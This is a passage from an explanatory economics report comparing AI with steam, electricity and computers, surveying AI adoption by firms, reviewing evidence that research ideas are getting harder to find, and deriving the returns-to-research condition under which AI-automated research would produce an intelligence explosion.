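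Crafts's comparison with electricity is less secure. Electricity's contribution to yearly productivity growth peaked at 0.98 percentage points in the 1920s, but about 0.7 points of that were spillovers, and without them the contribution would fall to about 0.3. Crafts based the spillover figure on David and Wright, who compared industries and found that productivity accelerated more where factories had adopted unit drive. They attributed 2.4 percentage points of manufacturing's yearly productivity growth to unit drive, and manufacturing made up roughly 30% of the economy, which gives about 0.7 points for the economy as a whole. Industries that adopted unit drive may also have differed in other ways, so much of electricity's place in the table depends on one uncertain estimate.

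Computers' measured contribution is also higher because American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, counting a machine twice as powerful at the same price as a large price cut. Crafts had no such adjustment for steam engines or electric motors. Without the adjustment for computers, their contribution before 1995 would be a little under 0.2 points lower, which would make it roughly equal to electricity's in 1899–1929 and still far larger than steam's.

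Productivity growth rose from 1.54% a year in 1991–1995 to 2.43% in 1996–2001. The contribution of computers and related equipment rose by 0.92 percentage points, slightly more than the whole increase. Some economists at the time thought the business cycle explained part of the surge, since firms can temporarily raise output per hour in a boom by working their staff and machines harder.

Estimates of the productivity surge outside the computer industry also changed with newer data. In 2001, Crafts cited estimates in which total factor productivity growth outside the industries making computers contributed 1.13 percentage points a year in 1996–2000, up from 0.51 in 1974–1995. This looked like the long-awaited spillover from using computers. In the version he used two years later, which ran through 2001, this contribution fell from 0.61 points in 1991–1995 to 0.47 in 1996–2001. Estimates of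 AI's effect based on a few quarters of recent productivity data will probably be similarly unstable.

### How long countries take to adopt a technology

A technology's effect on a country depends on how widely people use it and how much each user gains. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003) compared the spread of electricity from 1894, when a hydroelectric plant opened at Niagara Falls, with that of information technology from 1971, when Intel introduced its first microprocessor. Labour productivity grew more slowly in both periods than in the decades before, but the slowdown associated with computers had started more than ten years before the microprocessor.

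Jovanovic and Rousseau found that firms adopted computers more slowly than they had adopted electricity, even though the price of computing fell at least a hundred times faster. They did not know why, but electricity may have been more profitable, or firms may have put off buying computers because they expected prices to keep falling. Households adopted the personal computer about as fast as they had adopted electricity, which had reached nearly 70% of American homes by 1929.

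The comparison between firms is rough, because Jovanovic and Rousseau measured electricity by its share of factory horsepower and computers by their share of all capital. Electric motors supplied about 78% of factory power in 1929, but Crafts estimates that income from electrical equipment was only about 0.6% of national income. A technology can take over an entire task and still be a tiny part of the capital stock, and computers could never make up 78% of all capital, however much people relied on them.

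Comparisons between countries use a more uniform measure, the adoption lag, or the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found an average lag of 45 years, with shorter lags for newer technologies. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) extended the work to 31 technologies in 139 countries.

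| Technology | Year of invention | Average adoption lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computer | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric car | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

Records seldom go back to the first telephone in a country, so economists infer the starting date from the shape of later growth. The use of a technology typically rises steeply at first and then more gradually. If two countries have similar incomes and telephone use is levelling off faster in one, that country probably started more recently. Some of the estimated dates are impossible because they fall before the technology was invented. Fink and colleagues discarded the worst of these, along with the imprecise estimates, and kept 57% of their estimates.

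Across the whole sample, the adoption lag shrinks by about 1.1% for each year later that a technology was invented, so it halves roughly every sixty years. Part of the decline for the newest technologies may arise because the records end in 2023 and cannot yet include a country that will take thirty years to adopt 4G. This cutoff does not explain the short lags for the personal computer, which had fifty years to spread but has an average lag of 14 years, with almost no country above 19.

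Solar power and electric cars are exceptions to the trend, which suggests that technologies spread quickly when they can use networks and devices people already have. The measured lag also depends on the starting date chosen. Fink and colleagues, for example, date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype.

The adoption lag measures when a country starts using a technology, but not how much the country uses it. On average, developing economies use technologies about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. A high figure can still overstate actual use. For 4G, Fink and colleagues counted everyone living within reach of a network, whether or not they had a phone.

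A country can also adopt a technology early but wait a long time for higher productivity while it reorganises work. An article published by the IMF (2025) notes this delay for steam, electricity and computers. Adoption lags have become much shorter, but reorganisation may not have sped up as much.

### Two per cent growth for 150 years

Average income per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year since 1870, a rate that raises income almost twentyfold in 150 years. Electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during this period, and several of them took over some research work. An ordinary desktop computer is now roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best computers of the early 1970s. The Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by an editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, describes the economist Charles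 Jones's observation that none of these advances seems to have changed the long-run growth rate.

This record is good evidence against expecting an ordinary general-purpose technology to raise growth permanently, and 2% is a sensible starting point for a forecast. (Jones puts the modest gains from cheap computing down to weak links, tasks that cannot easily be replaced by more of other tasks.)

The blog suggests that the run of inventions that included electricity and computers may have been necessary just to keep growth at 2%. In terms of the idea production function, new tools and new researchers would have roughly offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The chart alone cannot show whether this happened or whether the tools made little difference.

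The long average also hides changes that people would notice. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year for a decade makes a country about 5% richer, which is a lot of money but barely visible on a chart where income rises twentyfold. The 2% rate is not fixed, either. In the older British figures that Crafts cites, economic growth rose from 0.6% a year in 1760–1780 to 2.4% in 1831–1873.

The record also includes no technology that did most of researchers' work, so it is no test of what would happen if AI did.

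### The productivity J-curve

If reorganisation takes a lot of time and money, productivity statistics may be misleading for years after a technology arrives. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argued that firms adopting a general-purpose technology first build assets that statisticians mostly do not count, such as new procedures, retrained staff and redesigned products. This work uses hours and money right away, but the assets are not counted as output, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Later the assets raise sales, and because they are not counted as capital either, measured productivity rises above its true level. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

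Suppose a firm's workers produce 100 units of output a year. For three years, a tenth of them stop making products and redesign the firm's procedures around a new technology, so measured output falls to 90. Statisticians record a 10% drop in productivity because they don't count the new procedures as output. The firm is as productive as before, since it produces 90 units of goods and 10 units of new procedures each year.

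In the fourth year, everyone returns to making products, and the new procedures lift output to 106. Statisticians see the same number of workers producing 6% more than at the start and record a gain in total factor productivity. But the firm spent 30 units of work on its procedures, and if a normal return on such an investment is 20% a year, that return accounts for all 6 extra units. Measured productivity was 10% too low and is now 6% too high, while the firm's underlying efficiency never changed. If output had risen to 115, 9 of the 15 extra units would be a true gain.

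Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated the size of these hidden assets from firms' stock market values. If investors pay much more for a company than its buildings and machines are worth, some of the difference probably reflects assets missing from its accounts. The economists estimated that correcting for the assets tied to research, software and computer hardware would put American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official level. Market values also rise with monopoly power and optimism, so they are an uncertain measure of procedures and skills.

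The J-curve plausibly explains why factories gained so little from their first motors. It needs separate support as an explanation of weak results from AI, because productivity would also dip if firms were spending money on something that did not work. Useful evidence would show whether firms are actually building new procedures.

### Counting the users of AI

AI has reached individual users very quickly. OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people were using ChatGPT each week, less than three years after its release. Most of them needed no new wiring or equipment because they already had a phone or computer. Figures for firms are much less consistent.

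The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, the longest regular series on AI use by American firms, estimated that 5% of firms used AI in February 2024 and 18% in December 2025. Some of the increase comes from a change in wording. Until November 2025, the bureau asked whether firms used AI in producing goods or services, but it now asks about any business function. The share on the new question had reached 22% by the summer of 2026.

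Other surveys find far higher adoption. The consulting firm McKinsey found in 2025 that 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business. Baily and colleagues attribute much of the difference to who answered. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of 200,000 firms, very few of which are large, while McKinsey's respondents are mostly large corporations that were convenient to reach.

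In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) asked the same questions of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Working with the central banks in three of the countries helped them recruit executives and check their identities, which matters because paid online surveys of executives can attract many impostors. They found that 69% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, most often to generate text. Larger and more productive firms were more likely to use it, and older firms less likely.

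| What was counted | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|
| American firms, Census Bureau's old question | 5% | February 2024 |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 9% | February 2024 |
| American firms, Census Bureau's new question | 18% | December 2025 |
| Firms in four countries, Yotzov and colleagues | 69% | November 2025 to January 2026 |
| Organisations answering McKinsey | 88% | 2025 |
| American workers who had ever used AI at work, Gallup | 50% | late 2025 |
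| American workers who used AI at work every day, Gallup | 13% | late 2025 |

None of these adoption figures is comparable with the share of factory horsepower from electric motors. A firm counts as an adopter if one employee uses a chatbot to draft letters, whereas the horsepower share measures how much of factories' power came from motors. Hours of use would be a closer equivalent. The executives in the survey by Yotzov and colleagues used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, under 4% of a 40-hour week. By that measure, AI in late 2025 was closer to electricity in 1899, when motors supplied less than 5% of factory power, than to electricity in the 1920s. Hours of use are also an imperfect measure, because an AI agent may work unattended for a long time.

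### Effects that firms report and expect

About nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected their firm's productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years. Slightly more reported no effect on employment. Most executives know their firm's sales per employee, but few could tell whether AI had changed it by half a per cent, so those whose firms had small gains probably reported no effect. Many firms had also used AI for only part of the three years.

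The result still limits how large the effect can have been. If one firm in ten had gained 5% over the three years and the rest nothing, the average gain would be 0.5%, or less than 0.2 percentage points a year. Steam contributed about that much in the 1830s and 1840s.

The same executives expected much larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%. Yotzov and colleagues also surveyed employees, but only in the United States. Those employees expected AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

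Spread over three years, 1.4% is a little under half a percentage point a year, and the American figure is three-quarters of a point. If the executives are right, AI will soon add more to annual productivity growth than steam did at its peak, and about as much as computers did between 1974 and 1990. Executives know their own plans better than economists do, but they have little experience with AI on which to base a forecast, and their estimates leave out firms that do not exist yet.

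Economists' forecasts range more widely. Yotzov and colleagues cite one by Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and one by Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani, who think generative AI could raise annual labour productivity growth by 1.5 percentage points for a decade, which would compound to about 16%. The forecasts use different measures of productivity, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Acemoglu also expects AI to perform far fewer tasks profitably within ten years than Briggs and Kodnani do.

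National statistics cannot yet show how much AI has raised productivity. When technology companies build data centres, capital per worker rises, and growth accounting attributes some growth to AI even if the customers gain nothing. A cyclical upturn can raise productivity at the same time, and later revisions can change the size of the measured increase, as they did for the late 1990s. A year of strong American productivity growth would therefore be consistent with either a large or a very small effect of AI.

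A survey of 734 American executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) gives some evidence on the J-curve. They also found a productivity paradox like those of earlier technologies, and thought it probably reflected revenue that firms had yet to receive. But most firms made only shallow use of AI, mainly through subscriptions. Unlike in earlier waves of technology, the typical firm had added little capital, partly because AI suppliers own some of the equipment. Still, a firm that buys subscriptions and changes little else is not making the hidden investments that the J-curve requires, so it has less reason to expect a productivity surge later.

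### More code, but not as much more software

Software is a good place to look for early effects, because programmers adopted AI sooner than most workers and leave detailed records of what they do. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not show a corresponding increase. MIT Sloan described these results in an article titled *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*

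Output is likely to rise less than activity. Before a company releases a program, people have to decide what it should do, review the code, test it and fix bugs. If AI speeds up only the coding, unfinished work piles up at the next stage. Code that took less effort to write may also be worth less, and programmers may split their work into smaller changes, which raises activity without adding output.

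Releases are also an imperfect measure, since one release can contain a single correction or a year of work. Downloads depend on how much software people want, and users' attention may be limited. Even so, 30% is a better estimate than 180% of how much more software reached users, and studies that count lines of code or completed tasks probably overstate the economic gain. Similarly, a scientist using AI may produce more drafts and experiments without making more discoveries.

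### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They accept that AI models are improving quickly, but argue that better models are only the first stage. Developers must then turn them into reliable products, people must learn to use those products, and organisations must change their procedures, rules and division of labour. Each stage has its own speed, and the later ones depend mostly on how fast people and institutions can change.

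Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of error also slows adoption. A hospital cannot let a program make decisions about patients just because it did well in an examination. Doctors have to find out how it fails in practice, which takes time and sometimes goes badly, and regulators rightly demand evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor add that a large number of users can hide how little those people use AI, which fits the executives' 1.5 hours of use a week and the small share of workers who use it daily.

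The evidence on adoption lags weakens part of this argument, because earlier technologies spread at different speeds. Countries took an average of 49 years to adopt electricity and 6 years to adopt the internet. Firms can use AI through networks and devices they already own. AI might also speed up the later stages of adoption in a way that electric motors could not, by writing the software that connects it to a company's records or by teaching employees to use it. If AI systems become good enough to take over a whole job, a firm might need to reorganise less, just as it can hire a capable person without needing a new building.

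So far, the surveys support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the economy as a whole. Firms have adopted AI quickly, but most report no effect on productivity, and the gap between code and releases suggests that people remain a constraint even in an industry that adopted AI early. These observations cover only the first three years, and most of the firm surveys predate the newest systems, so they are weaker evidence about the next ten years.

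The argument from slow diffusion is also weaker for research on AI itself. Electricity raised national productivity only after thousands of factories had rebuilt their production floors. AI could speed up its own development if a few companies changed how their researchers work, and these companies have the technical skill, the newest models and a strong commercial reason to do so. Hospitals and law firms would not have to adopt AI first. AI research could therefore speed up long before national productivity rose, although most of the economy would still benefit from the resulting systems only after the slower stages of adoption.

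## Measurements of research effort and research productivity

If machines did AI research, the speedup in AI progress would depend partly on how much extra research achieves, and the only long records of this come from human researchers. Since the 1930s, the United States has increased its research effort about 23-fold, yet the country's productivity has grown no faster. Economists disagree about the reasons, and both research effort and output are hard to measure.

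### Ideas that everyone can use at once

A car company that wants to double its output can build a second factory. It has to pay for another building, more machines and more workers, but it can reuse the car's design and the assembly line's layout for free. In 1990 the economist Paul Romer based a theory of growth on the fact that ideas can be reused in this way. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine article on the later debate, explains that giving each worker more machines brings smaller and smaller gains, so a country that only accumulated machines would eventually stop growing. It adds that new ideas offset these shrinking gains because every factory can use them.

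People have to come up with the ideas. In Romer's model, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers (λ = 1 and β = 0 in the idea production function), so doubling their number permanently doubles the growth rate.

Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that American history did not fit this model, because the number of researchers had risen enormously while growth had stayed level or slowed. In his own model β is above zero, so growth stays constant only if S^λ rises as fast as A^β. With λ = 1 and β = 3, for example, the number of researchers has to grow by 3% a year to keep technology improving by 1% a year. The share of people who do research cannot rise forever, so long-run growth in his model depends on a growing population.

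### How to count ideas and researchers

The best-known test of the two models is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. It defines research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If Romer's model is right, this ratio should stay constant.

Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, so a discovery that raises crop yields by one bushel counts for less when yields are already high. They acknowledge that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

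They measured effort as research spending divided by the average earnings of male college graduates. A laboratory that spends $10 billion when graduates earn $100,000 has 100,000 "effective researchers", even if it employs half that many and spends the rest of the money on equipment. The measure also partly corrects for differences in ability. If a laboratory runs out of first-rate scientists and hires weaker ones at lower pay, its measured effort rises by less than its headcount.

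Adjusting the spending only for consumer prices would have biased the test. Wages rise as technology improves, so a laboratory with the same staff spends more each year even after adjusting for inflation. Its research productivity would seem to fall even though the same people were producing the same growth.

### The American economy since the 1930s

For the whole country, Bloom and colleagues measured output by the growth of total factor productivity in each decade, and effort by investment in "intellectual property products", which is mostly research and development but also includes software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effort rose by a factor of 23, or 4.3% a year, while productivity growth fell by a little under half. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13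 or 14 years to keep growing at the same pace.

These figures assume that researchers do not duplicate one another's work (λ = 1). If λ is 0.75, a 23-fold increase in effort should produce only about 10.5 times as many ideas. Research productivity then falls by a factor of about 19, still a large decline.

Several economists had argued in the late 1990s that national totals could be misleading. As an economy grows, it makes more kinds of products, and its researchers spread across them. If a country has twice as many researchers and twice as many products, each product has as many researchers as before and might improve just as quickly. Bloom and colleagues therefore looked at individual technologies, where this explanation should not apply.

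### Computer chips

The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. This regularity is called Moore's Law. To find out how many researchers this growth required, Bloom and colleagues collected data on research spending at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment manufacturers from around the world. They used patents to estimate how much of the research at conglomerates such as IBM and Samsung was on semiconductors.

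Between 1971 and 2014, research effort rose by a factor of 18, or about 6.8% a year, while the growth rate of chip density stayed the same. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed about one-eighteenth as much to that growth rate as a researcher in 1971. If research productivity had stayed constant, the growth rate would also have risen by a factor of 18, and chip density would have doubled about every six weeks.

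The measured decline in research productivity depends on which firms' research is included. A narrow measure, which weights each firm's spending by the share of its patents that are in semiconductors, gives an eightfold decline, and a broad measure gives a 26-fold decline. Counting Intel alone gives a 347-fold decline. The blog Nintil suggests that some companies may have become worse at research, rather than research becoming harder. But Intel was very young in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the industry's research, so its spending would have risen enormously in any case. Every industry-wide measure shows at least an eightfold decline.

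Missing data could also exaggerate the decline if firms that later disappeared did much of the early research. Bloom and colleagues included firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor to limit this error. Discoveries in other fields that improve chips, such as materials science, would have the opposite effect, because they would make chip researchers look more productive than they are.

### Crops, medicine and companies

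For corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat, Bloom and colleagues compared yields per acre with spending on breeding, bioengineering and crop protection. They left out research on farm machinery, which saves labour rather than raising yields. Yields grew by about 1.5% a year between 1969 and 2009, while research effort grew by a factor of 6 to 24, depending on the crop. Research productivity for crop yields fell by about 5% a year. They found a similar rate of decline in medicine, where they measured output by the fall in deaths from cancer and heart disease.

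These technologies have unusually good records and may not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also examined publicly traded companies in many industries. Research productivity fell in more than 85% of the companies, by about 10% a year on average. The company data are less reliable than the case studies, partly because a firm's growth depends on many things besides its research.

### Returns to research

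The annual decline in research productivity is a poor measure for comparing fields. It was steeper for chips than for crops, but chips also improved far faster, so their researchers used up the easier ideas sooner. A better measure is how much a field improves for a given increase in research effort.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) calls the usual measure r, the returns to research. It is the ratio λ/β, or the percentage by which a technology eventually improves when cumulative research effort rises by 1%. Doubling all the research ever done on a technology eventually doubles its performance if r is 1, but improves it by only 26% if r is one-third.

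The simplest way to estimate r uses the condition for steady growth, which is that S^λ and A^β rise at the same rate. Under that condition, λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology, so dividing the growth rate of technology by that of effort gives λ/β. The table applies this method to the figures above, assuming that American total factor productivity grows by roughly 1 to 2% a year.

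| Technology | Improvement per year | Growth of research effort per year | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.8% | about 5 |
| Crop yields, 1969–2009 | 1.5% | 4.5 to 7.9% | about 0.2 to 0.3 |
| American economy, 1930s–2000s | 1 to 2% | 4.3% | about 0.2 to 0.5 |

By this measure, research on chips had by far the highest returns, even though research productivity fell by a factor of 18. Each doubling of chip density increased the effort needed for the next doubling by only about 14%. For the economy, an r of one-third means that after total factor productivity doubles, further growth at the same rate requires eight times as much research effort.

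The values of r also depend on the units used to measure progress. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip does not double its user's productivity. If a chip's value rose only with the square root of its density, r for chips would be about 2.5 instead of 5. An estimate for one technology is therefore a guide to another only if the two measures of progress are equally meaningful.

### Why research might be getting harder

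The most common explanation is that people find the easier ideas first. Once researchers have found the easy ways to shrink a transistor, they have to try the harder ones.

Benjamin Jones argued for another explanation in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'* (2004): as knowledge accumulates, each generation of researchers has to learn more before it can add anything. Researchers can shorten their training by specialising, but specialists can do less alone and depend more on teams. A writer in NASA's ASK Magazine (2013) describes a friend who earned a doctorate in organic chemistry 35 years earlier. His examiners expected him to know the whole subject reasonably well, which he now thought would be foolish to attempt.

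In later work, published in 2009, Benjamin Jones found that inventors were older when they obtained their first patent and that research teams had grown. Both findings fit his explanation without proving it. Teams might also grow because dividing equipment among separate teams is expensive, or because travel and communication have become cheaper.

The two explanations have different implications. Better education might reduce the burden of knowledge, but it would not bring back the easy ideas.

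### A shrinking population

If growth needs ever more researchers, a falling population is a serious problem. In high-income countries, women already have fewer than two children on average. Charles Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, showed that under standard growth models, living standards stagnate as a permanently shrinking population eventually vanishes. Even the best possible policy can fail to prevent this outcome if a government adopts it too late.

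The reason is that a shrinking population can do only a limited amount of research in total. Suppose a country has a million researchers and the number falls by 1% a year. Over all future years, they will do about 100 million person-years of research. With λ = 1, β = 3 and technology initially growing by 1% a year, that research would raise the level of technology by at most about 59%. These values are illustrative, but any β above zero leads to a ceiling here.

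Past growth also depended heavily on changes that cannot continue forever, such as sending a larger share of people to university and into research. A calculation from Charles Jones's work, highlighted in the For Our Posterity blog post *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers*, attributes 1.7 percentage points of America's 2% annual growth since the 1950s to such temporary sources. The post also mentions that talented people whom research has missed, including many women and many people in China and India, could help, as could AI that assists or replaces researchers.

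### Growth or ideas

Teresa Fort and colleagues (2025) argued that growth has become harder to find, but ideas have not. According to Asterisk, they linked census records of American firms to patents so they could count inventions directly instead of inferring them from growth. The average firm's ratio of patents to research spending was about 50% higher than in 1977. The ratio varied too much for them to be sure it had risen, but they found no sign of a steep fall.

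Fort and colleagues also counted breakthrough patents, because a rise in patents might only reflect more trivial ones. A breakthrough patent's text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Firms produced about three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. But the average patent's stock market value had fallen, which suggests that companies were earning less from their inventions.

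Asterisk attributes the slowdown in productivity to weaker competition. National productivity rises when efficient firms take customers from inefficient ones, and other research on American firms has found that this now happens less. A good invention does little to raise national productivity if the company that owns it cannot expand, just as better seeds do not raise average yields if farmers don't buy them.

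This is a reasonable objection to the crop and national figures, but it does not explain the chip results, because chip density is a technical measure and manufacturers did sell the denser chips. The size of the national decline is also a problem for the argument. Even if productivity growth had never slowed since the 1930s, research productivity would have fallen 23-fold, because research effort rose 23-fold. Markets could explain this only if they had wasted nearly all the additional ideas.

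The market explanation is more plausible for recent decades because the decline in research productivity was much smaller. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell only 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s.

Patents are also an unreliable count of ideas. Changes in the law affect how many patents companies file, and an earlier review by Zvi Griliches (1994) described a decline in patents per research dollar. Even if Fort and colleagues counted correctly, each new patent may add a smaller percentage to the stock of technology as that stock grows. This percentage matters more than the number of patents for predicting the pace of progress. If it falls, a country could need more researchers to keep growing at the same rate, even if each researcher is as inventive as before.

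### Less able researchers and slow results

Part of the decline may come from a fall in researchers' average ability. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argued that the most able people went into research first and less able people joined as the workforce expanded. They combined a model of occupational choice with earnings data and concluded that the fall was substantial.

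This matters for forecasts. Suppose a country's ten best scientists make ten discoveries each, and the next ten make five each. When the country hires the second group, average discoveries per scientist fall from 10 to 7.5, although no discovery has become harder to make. If the country stops expanding its research workforce, the average stops falling. Ekerdt and Wu therefore regard a large part of the measured decline as temporary.

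Dividing research spending by wages should already correct for some of this, since less able researchers usually earn less. But pay is an imperfect measure of ability, and the average graduate wage does not show how good the last person hired was at research. If Ekerdt and Wu are right, β is smaller and r larger than the simple calculation suggests.

Alston and Pardey (2022), in *Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find?*, objected to dividing each year's productivity growth by the same year's number of researchers. Using examples from agriculture, they pointed out that research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over many years but can lose value.

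A delay between research and its results does not by itself make research productivity falsely appear to decline. If effort grows steadily by 4.3% a year and results take twenty years, today's growth comes from research done by a workforce less than half the current size. Research productivity is then more than twice as high as measured, but the ratio is the same every year, so the rate of decline is unchanged. Delays distort the trend when the growth of effort speeds up or slows down. Loss of knowledge matters more in farming, where some research only maintains existing yields.

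### How uncertain the estimates are

Erdil and colleagues reviewed the difficulties of estimating the idea production function and thought that current methods could not solve many of the measurement problems. In computer chess, for example, research effort could mean the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a new field, the first number can grow much faster than the second, so using it gives a much lower r for the same progress. Neither count includes the computing power that programmers used for their experiments.

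Progress can be equally hard to measure. Total factor productivity is calculated as a remainder, so any error in the figures for output or inputs carries over into it. One estimate of its growth in China between 1978 and 2004 is 3.6% a year, while another, based on different figures for national output, is roughly zero. The first would imply that research and other improvements contributed a lot to growth, and the second that they contributed almost nothing.

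Better statistics cannot always solve these problems. The equation has three unknown values (θ, λ and β), so even with perfect data, researchers need at least four measurements of the technology. In practice, effort and technology often both rise smoothly, so it is hard to separate one effect from another. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort explains progress significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect. That assumption is surely wrong, but the data are too weak to rule it out.

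Earlier estimates therefore vary widely. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) collects several, many of them based on patents. In these estimates, a 1% increase in research inputs raises the flow of new ideas by 0.1% to 0.85%, and a 1% increase in existing knowledge raises it by 0.02% to 1.44%. If the effect of existing knowledge were above 1%, ideas would become easier to find as knowledge accumulates, the opposite of what Bloom and colleagues found. Their broad finding that constant growth has required much more research is far more secure than any particular value of r.

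### From human researchers to AI researchers

Some causes of the decline would affect AI researchers as much as human ones. If the easy ways to improve a technology have already been used, AI researchers would also have to look for harder ones, although a better researcher might find ideas that people have missed.

Other causes are specific to people. A country that doubles its research workforce has to hire less able scientists, but a company can run a second copy of an AI system that is just as able as the first. Each copy also starts with everything the first one learned in training. If falling ability and the burden of knowledge explain much of the human record, estimates based on that record are too pessimistic about AI.

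Copies of an AI system could also do worse than the same number of people, because they might all pursue the same ideas and make the same mistakes, while researchers with different training try different approaches. This would lower λ, the gain from adding researchers at one time.

In the data on human research, the measure of "effective researchers" also combines staff with machines, and a company that increases its research budget usually adds both. The data contain no precedent for an AI company that suddenly gains a million software researchers but no more experimental compute (computing power for testing ideas).

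Research effort also grew gradually in the past, by about 4% a year in the American economy and 7% a year in the chip industry, which gave people time to divide up the work. Bloom and colleagues noted that duplication could be worse if a country tried to double its research within a single year. AI could increase effort much faster than that, so an r estimated from decades of gradual growth may greatly overstate the immediate gain.

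## Growth models in which machines do the research

The historical records of research productivity cover human researchers, whose numbers depend on births, schooling and budgets. Economists have also modelled an economy in which machines do the research and the research improves the machines. In these models, growth can speed up without limit, but only under conditions missing from the earliest argument for an intelligence explosion.

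### Good's argument and its missing premise

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

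I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion assumes that each machine can design a better one, but an explosion also requires each improvement to make the next one large enough, or quick enough, to keep the pace of improvement from falling. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the successor designs one that is 5% better, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first.

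*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the photocopier as an example of feedback that died out. The Xerox 914 of 1959, the first successful plain-paper copier, saved the Xerox staff designing its successor some trips to the library, but copying papers was a tiny part of their work.

### Deriving the condition

The idea production function makes the missing premise exact. Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, so that a company with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers when A doubles. If these systems do all the research, research effort is proportional to A, or S = c · A, where c depends on the number of chips. Replacing S in the idea production function gives:

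dA/dt = θ · (c · A)^λ · A^(1−β)

Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

Everything on the right except A is constant. A rise in A supplies more researchers, which multiplies the growth rate by A^λ, but it also uses up the easier ideas, which divides the growth rate by A^β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, stays steady if they are equal, and slows down if λ is smaller. The returns to research, r, are λ/β, so the threshold is r = 1. This means that growth doesn't slow down as long as doubling all the research ever done on the software at least doubles its efficiency.

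The table works through three cases with λ = 0.75. In each one, the first doubling of A takes 12 months.

| | r = 1.5 (β = 0.5) | r = 1 (β = 0.75) | r = 0.75 (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 10.1 months | 12 months | 14.3 months |
| Fifth doubling | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold improvement) | 5.2 years | 10 years | 24.6 years |

With r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 16% less time than the one before. These times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would take only 6.3 years in total. The equation therefore gives infinite efficiency on a definite date, which is the strict economic sense of an intelligence explosion. If software is improving at rate g today, that date is 1/((λ−β) · g) years away. No real quantity becomes infinite, so the result means that progress would keep accelerating until something outside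 the equation stopped it, such as a physical limit on how efficient software can be.

Automation still speeds up progress greatly when r is below one. In the last column, progress slows, but AI researchers double A ten times in about 25 years. With the same β and a fixed number of human researchers, A would rise by the same absolute amount each year, and ten doublings would take 1,023 years.

Whether r is just above or just below the dividing line also makes only a modest difference in the short run. With λ still at 0.75, ten doublings take about 9 years if r is 1.05 and a little over 11 years if r is 0.95. Growth accelerates forever in the first case and fades in the second, but it would be hard to tell them apart for several years.

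The condition assumes that doubling A is equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. But better software might also make each AI researcher more able. If doubling A were equivalent to quadrupling the number of researchers, S would grow with A², and r would only have to exceed one-half. If people still did part of the work, S would grow more slowly than A, and r would have to be higher.

### Automating research step by step

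The best-known economic treatment, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017), describes AI as the latest stage of an automation process that began at least two centuries ago. In its model, research and production both consist of many tasks. People do the tasks that have not been automated, and capital (machines of all kinds, including computers) does the rest.

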